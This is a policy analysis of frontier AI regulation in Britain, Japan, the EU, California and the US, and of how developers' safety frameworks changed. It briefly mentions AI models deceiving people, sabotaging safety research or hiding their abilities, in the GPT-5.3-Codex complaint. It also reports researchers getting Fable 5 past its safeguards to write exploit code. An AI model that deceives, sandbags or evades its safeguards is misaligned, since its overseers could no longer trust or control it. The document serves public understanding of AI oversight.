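The Labour Party won the British election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in Hansen's *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*. In November 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that she could not confirm the timing of any such bill, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). A year later the government still had not introduced one.

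Britain relies instead on the AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 that tests models with their developers' agreement. The AI minister said in a speech that it has over a hundred technical experts (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). This is probably more expertise than most regulators of frontier AI have. The European unit that evaluates the most advanced models, for example, has fewer than 40 staff.

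The arrangement's weakness became obvious in 2026, when the Trump administration blocked testers outside the United States from accessing leading American models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the institute had resumed testing by 12 October, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British law could have kept an untested model off the British market until testing resumed. It might not have prevented the interruption, since an American company could not give British testers access that its own government forbade.

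In the same speech, Narayan recalled that Parliament created factory inspectors in 1833 because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. Britain now has skilled inspectors for frontier AI but no law for them to enforce. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and said the government would consider rules on reporting AI incidents under a cybersecurity bill already in Parliament. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, replied that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She adds in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that any reporting duty might apply only to the operators of essential services that suffer an attack.

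Parliament is pushing for stronger safeguards. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments to the cybersecurity bill to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. On 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. These include no legal power to access models or stop a release, no controls on models used inside a company, and no mandatory incident reporting. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that each company sets its own safety threshold and decides whether it has met it.

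The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, a new regulator, separate from the institute, could pause risky training, prohibit a release and suspend a service. These powers go well beyond the disclosure laws in the American states. They would let an official overrule a developer's decision to release a model, though they would not amount to a general licence.

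The latest official position came on 30 November, when Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a committee of senior MPs that humans must keep control of AI. He proposed international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use, and he wants the G20 countries to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that he "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. It announces £500 million for work that includes testing frontier AI, but it does not announce a frontier AI bill.

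At the same hearing, Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that had called for a bill, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI for safety work. According to Byrne's transcript, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the prime minister answered that the companies were worried and wanted governments to intervene. That may be true, but British officials can't learn from his answer what was redacted.

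### Japan's move towards penalties

Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, mainly to encourage the use of AI. The government can investigate providers and give them guidance, but companies can choose whether to answer, and the law has no penalties. In a November 2026 draft, the government admitted that some companies did not cooperate, according to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026).

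That admission is useful evidence about voluntary oversight because Japan tried it under favourable conditions, with a statute, a responsible authority and no threat of punishment that might have made companies defensive. Within 18 months the government had concluded that it needed compulsory powers. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) reports that a working group considered an early version of the new rules on 11 November. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), dated 27 November, reports that a government panel presented the outline of a bill that day.

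Japan's draft bill would apply only to high-performance services that could do widespread harm. Providers would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats, and report serious harm, or a specific risk of it, to the government. If a provider fell short, the government would first recommend a correction, then order one if the provider ignored the recommendation without good reason. A provider would face a penalty only for defying the order or refusing a request for information. The Korean law also penalises defying an order rather than the original failure, but Japan's draft differs in penalising refusals to provide information.

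The Nikkei newspaper reported a maximum fine of 100 million yen, about $627,000. The official outline gives no figure and leaves open whether officials may inspect a company's premises. *일본, AI 안전 의무 법제화 추진*, the Korean broadcaster SBS's summary of Japanese reporting, says that the Japanese arms of OpenAI and Anthropic gave their views at a closed meeting of the working group. The government plans a public consultation and expects to send the bill to parliament in 2027, so the voluntary law will probably remain in force for at least most of that year.

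### How many jurisdictions have binding duties

The number of jurisdictions depends on the counting rule. Here a jurisdiction counts if its law places duties on companies because they develop highly capable general-purpose models, if those duties had begun to apply by 4 December 2026, and if the law provides a penalty, even if the authority has promised not to use it yet. The EU counts as one jurisdiction, and American states count separately.

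| Jurisdiction | Duties aimed at frontier developers | Date they apply | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | 2 August 2025 | Yes |
| California | Yes | 1 January 2026 | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | 22 January 2026 | Yes |
| New York | Yes | 1 January 2027 | No |
| Illinois | Yes | From 1 January 2027, in stages | No |
| China | No; the filing rules cover public AI services of any size | 15 August 2023 | No |
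| Japan | No; bill planned for 2027 | – | No |
| United Kingdom | No | – | No |

By this rule the total is three, and it will rise to five on 1 January 2027. Including China, whose filing rules bind its frontier developers when they serve the public, would raise the 2027 total to six. Counting national governments instead would give 28 (South Korea and the EU's 27 members) but leave out California, where several of the largest developers are based.

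### How far one jurisdiction's law reaches

Three laws can cover most frontier developers because there are at most 15 of these developers, by the US Commerce Department's 2024 estimate. Most of them want customers in many countries, and lawmakers can impose duties on developers as a condition of serving those customers. South Korea, for example, requires foreign companies including OpenAI and Google to appoint a local representative, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. Japan's draft would cover foreign services with enough Japanese users to pose a risk.

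The British committee notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. The same is true for South Korea and largely true for the EU, but both have imposed duties, which weakens this excuse for inaction.

A law can also help people in countries without one. The Amazon executive argued that companies often lose more from rebuilding a service for each country than from any one country's rules. A developer therefore has a reason to test a model once, to the strictest standard it faces, and sell the same model everywhere. Anyone in London can read a safety framework that a company publishes to comply with California's law. But the British government can't read a confidential incident report sent to California or the EU's AI Office unless the recipient shares it. Neither California nor the AI Office can order a developer to withdraw a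 model from the British market.

Japan's draft cites the incident-reporting deadlines in California, New York and Illinois as reference points for its own, so these state laws may influence Japanese practice even if a federal law later displaces them.

The reasoning fails when a company does not offer its model in the country. Nam (2026) reports in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* that the United States put an export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026, and that Ha warned in August that such controls could return at any time. A duty tied to serving Korean customers has little effect when the developer has none, although someone abroad could still use the model to attack Korean computers. Companies can also choose to withhold a model. Leaving the EU would cost a developer far more than leaving South Korea, so the smaller country has less power to insist on strict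 terms. This may be one reason South Korea's fines are so low, along with its wish to build up its own industry.

Another reason open-weight models are hard for national laws to reach is that their developer may have no customers or office in a country where thousands of people run copies. Narayan cited the spread of these models as a reason no country can manage the risks alone.

Internal use is a more serious gap. The AI Security Institute told the prime minister in November that companies were already using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. A company could do much of that work before it had anything to sell. The Hugging Face break-in in July began in a test environment, not with a customer. Japan's draft would apply only to services with users in the country. California's law covers internal models more clearly than the Chinese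 and EU rules do, and the state can enforce it where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters. Other countries' laws are a poor substitute at this stage of development for oversight by the government where the company works.

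## What developers changed in the first year of legal duties

Most companies covered by these laws had promised to write safety frameworks before any of the duties applied. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies pledged to publish their plans for managing severe risks, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve companies that had kept the promise, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Another six had made the promise but published nothing, including Mistral from France and Zhipu AI and MiniMax from China. That makes 18 companies, so some must have joined after the summit. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published.

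### The compliance documents

Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It did so 13 days before the law took effect. xAI last revised its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) two days before the law took effect, and states in it that the framework complies with SB 53. OpenAI (2026) published its equivalent document 147 days after the law took effect, and probably relied on its older Preparedness Framework until then.

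| Date | Company | Document | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | xAI | Risk management framework | Replaced a February draft |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Main safety policy |
| 19 December 2025 | Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | SB 53 and other legal duties |
| 30 December 2025 | xAI | Frontier AI Framework | SB 53 |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Voluntary policy |
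| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Main safety policy |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | SB 53 and the EU Code |
| 30 June 2026 | xAI | Frontier AI Framework, rewritten | Replaced the December version |

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two documents, one for legal duties and one for their own policy. Google DeepMind appears to use a single document for both. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) welcomes this and calls the separation unnecessary. A promise in a separate voluntary policy is probably much harder to enforce than one in the framework that California requires. The best argument for allowing two documents is that companies may promise more in one that no court will enforce.

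The laws did affect which risks the documents cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation as one of four risk categories, as the EU Code requires. Stelling and colleagues had found that only Google DeepMind's framework covered manipulation along with the three other main areas of risk, so OpenAI had apparently left manipulation out before. The addition is limited, since OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, sets no risk levels for manipulation, and expects to deal with it mostly by monitoring models after release.

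Anthropic's compliance framework also covers risks that its own policy does not. The February policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks and no longer mentions cyber operations, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison by GovAI researchers Williams and Freund. The December framework had included all three, and California's definition of catastrophic risk does too. The law has therefore probably kept some risks in a public document after the company dropped them from its own policy.

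### Release reports, outside testing and staff warnings

Most leading developers already published test results with new models, but xAI did so less reliably. According to Stelling and colleagues, it released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. California law now requires large developers to publish a report with each new model. Lawfare names xAI as an example of a company that the law would push to disclose more.

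Anthropic went further in 2026 and promised a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports cover released models and some internal ones, and explain why the company went ahead with them. Williams and Freund note that the reports contain roughly what SB 53 and the EU Code already require developers to give officials. Anthropic may have found it easier to publish this information because it had to write much of it anyway.

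Outside evaluation seems to have changed less. OpenAI says only that it "may solicit" input from external experts, but its document is just the public summary of the framework it must give the EU's AI Office, so it may have made firmer commitments in private. Google DeepMind says it will involve outsiders "as needed". Anthropic requires an outside review of a Risk Report if the company has significantly redacted it and the model is "highly capable", meaning roughly that the model could automate the work of top research teams in sensitive fields. In February Anthropic said none of its models yet required such a review, though it was running trials. None of the 12 companies in the SaferAI study promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference.

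OpenAI also describes how it handles incidents. It may learn of a problem from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. It then judges how serious the problem is, investigates, and decides whether any law requires a report. Officials will therefore usually hear about an incident only if OpenAI has classified it as reportable.

Changes to whistleblower procedures are the hardest to see from outside. Anthropic's framework already let staff report breaches anonymously, promised to protect them from retaliation, and ruled out contracts that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Stelling and colleagues scored it at 90% on this point. They scored OpenAI at 25% because it had a whistleblower policy but its framework did not promise protection from retaliation. OpenAI's new document mentions employee reports only as a way to detect incidents. SB 53 requires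 large developers to have an anonymous channel whether or not they describe it publicly, so the law could have improved a company's procedures without changing its framework.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% for decent information with important gaps, and 100% for the highest standard. Two researchers divided the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight, so Anthropic's overall score is:

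(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 ≈ 34%

| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

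These scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately demanding. But a company that matched the sample's best score on each criterion would get 54%, so most could score much higher by adopting what other companies' frameworks already contain. The scores measure what companies write rather than what they do, and they don't measure compliance with the EU Code, although some of the criteria resemble it. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

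The wording of the frameworks makes them hard to enforce. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms an outsider could check. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company broke a promise only to consider something.

SaferAI scored Anthropic's older voluntary policy rather than its compliance framework, so the study works best as a baseline. The Future of Life Institute's later *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but that these have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear rules about who decides. The index uses different criteria from SaferAI's, so the difference between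 their scores doesn't measure how much the frameworks improved.

### Rewriting the rules a company must follow

Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was assessing them, and both lost points. In February 2025 xAI had committed to letting outside testers try to defeat its safeguards. In August it said only that it "may" show them unredacted versions of its publications. In September Google DeepMind removed a numerical example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress, from one of its thresholds. Its new framework also let the company justify a release by arguing that the model added little risk beyond what competitors' models already posed. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes.

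The changes came just after the EU's duties began to apply and around the time California's legislature passed SB 53. This timing fits the worry that companies promise less once a promise is enforceable, but competition could explain the changes equally well. Google DeepMind's next version, published after SB 53 took effect, was also stronger in some respects, with an earlier trigger for assessing some risks and tougher security against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

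OpenAI now promises to publish a changelog within the 30 days that SB 53 allows, though it still decides what the new version contains. A changelog would have helped in 2025, when outsiders couldn't tell whether a company had made a change because it had learned something or because it was lowering its standards.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) shows how much a company can remove from its own safety policy. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensured commitments in such policies "can't be abandoned quietly" as models improved or competition increased. Sixty-seven days later, it released version 3.0 of the RSP, which dropped the company's best-known commitment. That commitment, made in 2023, was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. According to Firstpost, Anthropic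 blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic (2026) gives a fuller explanation. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company alone, and Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Williams and Freund report two more of the company's arguments. If Anthropic paused alone, less careful developers might take the lead, and the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

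The pledge had been weaker than it looked. From its second version, the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. In a comment on the LessWrong copy, a critic recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees described the policy as binding.

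Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but for future models it replaced its commitment to protect against theft by state hackers with a recommendation for the whole industry. It also published a list of safety goals that it will grade itself on but says are not hard commitments. Williams and Freund prefer an openly explained change to a promise that the company would not have kept. That is a reasonable defence of Anthropic, but it is less reassuring for a legislature that relies on companies' own commitments, because Anthropic withdrew this one as it was becoming expensive to keep.

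SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from removing the pledge. The pledge was in the company's voluntary policy, so the law probably didn't even require Anthropic to explain the removal. If the pledge had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could still have removed it, as long as it published the new version and its reasons.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a developer had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive said was the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the framework required extra safeguards at that level and that OpenAI did not appear to have used them, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*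 (Nolan, 2026). The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. The Midas Project replied that any clarification should have come before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous.

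A court could decide what the framework required by reading it, but would find it much harder to decide whether the model could work independently for long. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for this and relied on substitutes and expert judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for autonomous work. In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the allegation remained unproven.

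*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law provides no systematic way to check compliance. The Midas Project's complaint fits that prediction, since it relied on a rule and a report that OpenAI had published and that seemed to conflict. Before SB 53 applied, Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* similarly reported that xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 violated a policy the company had published in August 2025. Outsiders would probably need a whistleblower to learn of a breach that left no public evidence.

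OpenAI's May 2026 framework would make the same complaint harder to bring, because it defines three levels of cyber capability without specifying safeguards for each. OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures instead. It names this document as its framework under SB 53 but still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, so its engineers may be following more specific rules than the ones California can most easily enforce.

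### Separating the laws' effect from existing practice

The laws clearly led companies to write compliance documents, since the companies give compliance as the documents' purpose. It is much less clear whether the laws led anyone to test models more thoroughly, secure them better or delay a release. Anthropic describes SB 53 as formalising what responsible developers already did. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, found capability thresholds in nine existing policies and protection of model weights in 11, so neither is good evidence of a legal effect when it appears in a 2026 framework.

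One useful comparison would be to score the same 12 companies again on SaferAI's criteria, which the group intends to keep fixed, and see whether the companies covered by a law improved more than the others. Suppose, hypothetically, that the covered companies rose from 25% to 37% on average and the others from 15% to 21%:

(37 − 25) − (21 − 15) = 6 percentage points

The law's effect would then be about 6 points, if both groups would otherwise have improved equally. That assumption is doubtful, because the developers of the strongest models also get the most attention from journalists, investors and governments. The sample is small, and companies the law doesn't cover may copy those it does. The first scores should also predate the law's passage, since companies start preparing before a duty applies.

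A narrower comparison could focus on harmful manipulation, a risk that the EU Code requires its signatories to assess but SB 53 does not. Meta refused to sign the Code. If the signatories began testing their models for manipulation and Meta did not, the Code would be a likely reason, although Meta still has a general duty under the AI Act to assess systemic risks.

The companies that broke their Seoul promise to publish a framework could provide stronger evidence of the law's effect. Mistral signed the whole EU Code, but SaferAI listed it among the companies without a published framework. It may have given one to the AI Office privately. If Mistral published its first framework to meet a legal deadline, while companies without a deadline still published none, the law would be the most convincing explanation. The five companies that the Future of Life Institute credits with fuller frameworks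 can't provide this evidence, because all five had published a framework before SB 53 applied.

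## Federal control of model releases without a statute, April to September 2026

Congress had still passed no law on frontier developers, but between April and July 2026 federal officials influenced who could use four of the most capable American models. They mostly relied on requests and testing agreements, but in one case they used export controls, which took two models off the market within hours.

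### Testing agreements and the request about Mythos

The government first got access to unreleased models through agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* describes later agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, tests the models. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the first two agreements as giving NIST access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The report adds that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

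In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a model with such strong hacking abilities. Around the end of the month the White House asked the company not to give more organisations access. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, officials seemed worried that the model would reach the wrong people and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both new customers and the government. They had no specific authority to block a release and no threshold for when to step in. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but that would have worsened an already poor relationship.

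### The order dropped in May and signed in June

The federal government nearly adopted a formal process in May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch President Trump sign an order on 21 May, then cancelled about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned that morning and reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review could turn into licensing and help China catch up. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought that dropping the order made heavy-handed government more likely, because officials would still want access to models and would have to improvise in an emergency.

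Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June as Executive Order 14409. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, identifies two notable changes. The Commerce Department joined the agencies to be consulted, and the government's maximum early access fell from 90 days to 30, although some in the industry had wanted 14. The shorter period also makes the government's reviews more manageable. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that companies recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would have about six models under review at once with a 90-day window and two with a 30-day window.

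Section 3 of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The government develops a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
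2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", subject to rules on confidentiality and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

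The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model, although some news reports describe them as ending at public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage may last and doesn't specify what happens if officials find a model dangerous. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model would not be covered just because it was unusually helpful with biological weapons.

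Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It does not promise that the government will never block a model, and Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to selected organisations for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

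On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. The order applied worldwide and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. His letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

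The letter did not explain the danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the discovery, but it also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with the testimony of Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls. He told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI was the part of the department that did such assessments.

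The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about foreign military intelligence. It delivered the order as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that under three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked it.

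Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best available reply, which is that access could leak the technology itself because foreign companies can send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because, under the rules, giving a foreign national in the United States the machine-readable version of a program is not an export, even though a skilled engineer may be able to reconstruct the original code from it.

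A second letter on 26 June let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to major new models, staff to work beside its testers and computing power for its research. Anthropic says some of these commitments built on existing cooperation, but the export controls gave it a strong reason to agree to the rest.

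### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to offer GPT-5.6 to everyone in late June, but two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science, asked it to begin with a small group. Quartz (2026) reports that the group had 20 partners and that, according to a memo from Sam Altman, the government was approving access customer by customer. The limited release began on 26 June.

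According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. A source said that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that they now did this with such models. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the administration had cleared the model for wide release by 8 July, 12 days after the limited release.

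OpenAI described all this as cooperation. In the statement quoted by Fortune (2026), it called the arrangement a "short-term step" and said it did not want such access to become the "long-term default".

### The unpublished framework and the September Accord

The administration finished its framework by the 1 August deadline and presented it to companies at the White House on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The companies that attended, including Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

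The administration did not publish the framework. The Next Web reports that the benchmark and threshold are classified but the framework itself is not. An official said that its being unclassified did not oblige the White House to share it with everyone. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* notes that companies outside the meeting would have to decide whether to join a scheme they had not read.

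Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Excluding open models spares companies that give their models away, but early review matters most for those models because their release can't be undone.

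On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to police themselves, with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

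The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary published on the day of GPT-5.6's limited release, argues that the order had created an involuntary system of pre-release approval. Its main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to pass. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, reached the same conclusion in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argues that the president had taken control of the standards for new models, who could use them early and when the public could have them. It accepts that acting against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to the secrecy and the lack of authority from Congress.

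White House officials have called the framework voluntary, meaning companies can decline to take part. Section 3(c) supports this, but the evidence from the four models is mixed.

| Model | What the government did | Penalty for refusing | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Asked Anthropic not to widen access | None | Access stayed limited |
| Fable 5 | Required a licence for foreign users | Civil or criminal | Off for everyone from 12 June to 1 July |
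| Mythos 5 | Required a licence for foreign users | Civil or criminal | Off until 26 June, then back for approved organisations |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited first release | None stated | 20 partners from 26 June, clearance by 8 July |

Only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came under a legal licence requirement, and it applied to foreign users rather than to release itself. A company able to verify nationality could have kept serving Americans. Anthropic couldn't verify it, so the requirement amounted to a recall.

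It is harder to say whether OpenAI acted voluntarily with GPT-5.6. The company agreed to a request, but only two weeks after the government had forced its main rival's best models off the market. S&P Global (2026) reports that a congressman later asked Kessler, the head of export controls, whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. Companies that hear this from him can't treat participation as entirely optional.

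The April request is much weaker evidence, since Anthropic had already chosen to restrict Mythos. "Licensing in effect" is a fair description of what happened in June and early July to models with the strongest hacking abilities. It is less clearly true of the August framework, because all four decisions came before it. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy thinks developers are unlikely to decline to join, even if nothing forces them. Companies gain from helping to choose the partners who get a model early, and because the benchmark is secret, they can only find out whether a model is covered by asking.

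### How it compares with a licensing law

Speed is the informal system's clearest advantage. Officials withdrew Fable 5 three days after its release, whereas the EU's power to recall a model began two years after the AI Act entered into force. The 12-day wait for GPT-5.6 was far shorter than the FDA's ten-month target for new drugs. But even short delays are expensive for AI developers. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, argues in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that developers earn back the cost of a model in the few months before competitors match it. If that period lasts three months, 12 days is about 13% of it. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which has an interest in this argument, though in the spring he had already called the request about Mythos an improvised licensing regime.

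The lack of published criteria is harder to defend. Keeping the test questions secret prevents developers from training models on them, and China's standard is weaker here because companies write their own questions. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish the procedure, the time limits and the score that makes a model covered. The EU and California publish their thresholds, although those measure computation rather than hacking ability.

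A company's ability to appeal depends on which method officials use. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, but an export-control letter gives a judge something to review. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over one on 23 June. A request is much harder to challenge because the company has agreed to it. The informal route therefore avoids the conditions that courts would probably set for a licensing law, such as clear standards and prompt decisions. Anthropic asked for similar conditions on the day it lost Fable 5, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

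Representative Gregory Meeks told Kessler's hearing that any system run through private letters risks unequal treatment. Anthropic received an order with penalties, while OpenAI received a polite request. One innocent explanation is that Fable 5 was already on sale, while officials saw GPT-5.6 before its launch. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) takes the limits on GPT-5.6 to show that the government was not singling out Anthropic. The limits do suggest a wider policy, but the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and without published criteria an outsider can't rule out that this affected how officials treated the company. Smaller developers have a separate complaint, which is that the three largest helped shape a framework that others could not read.

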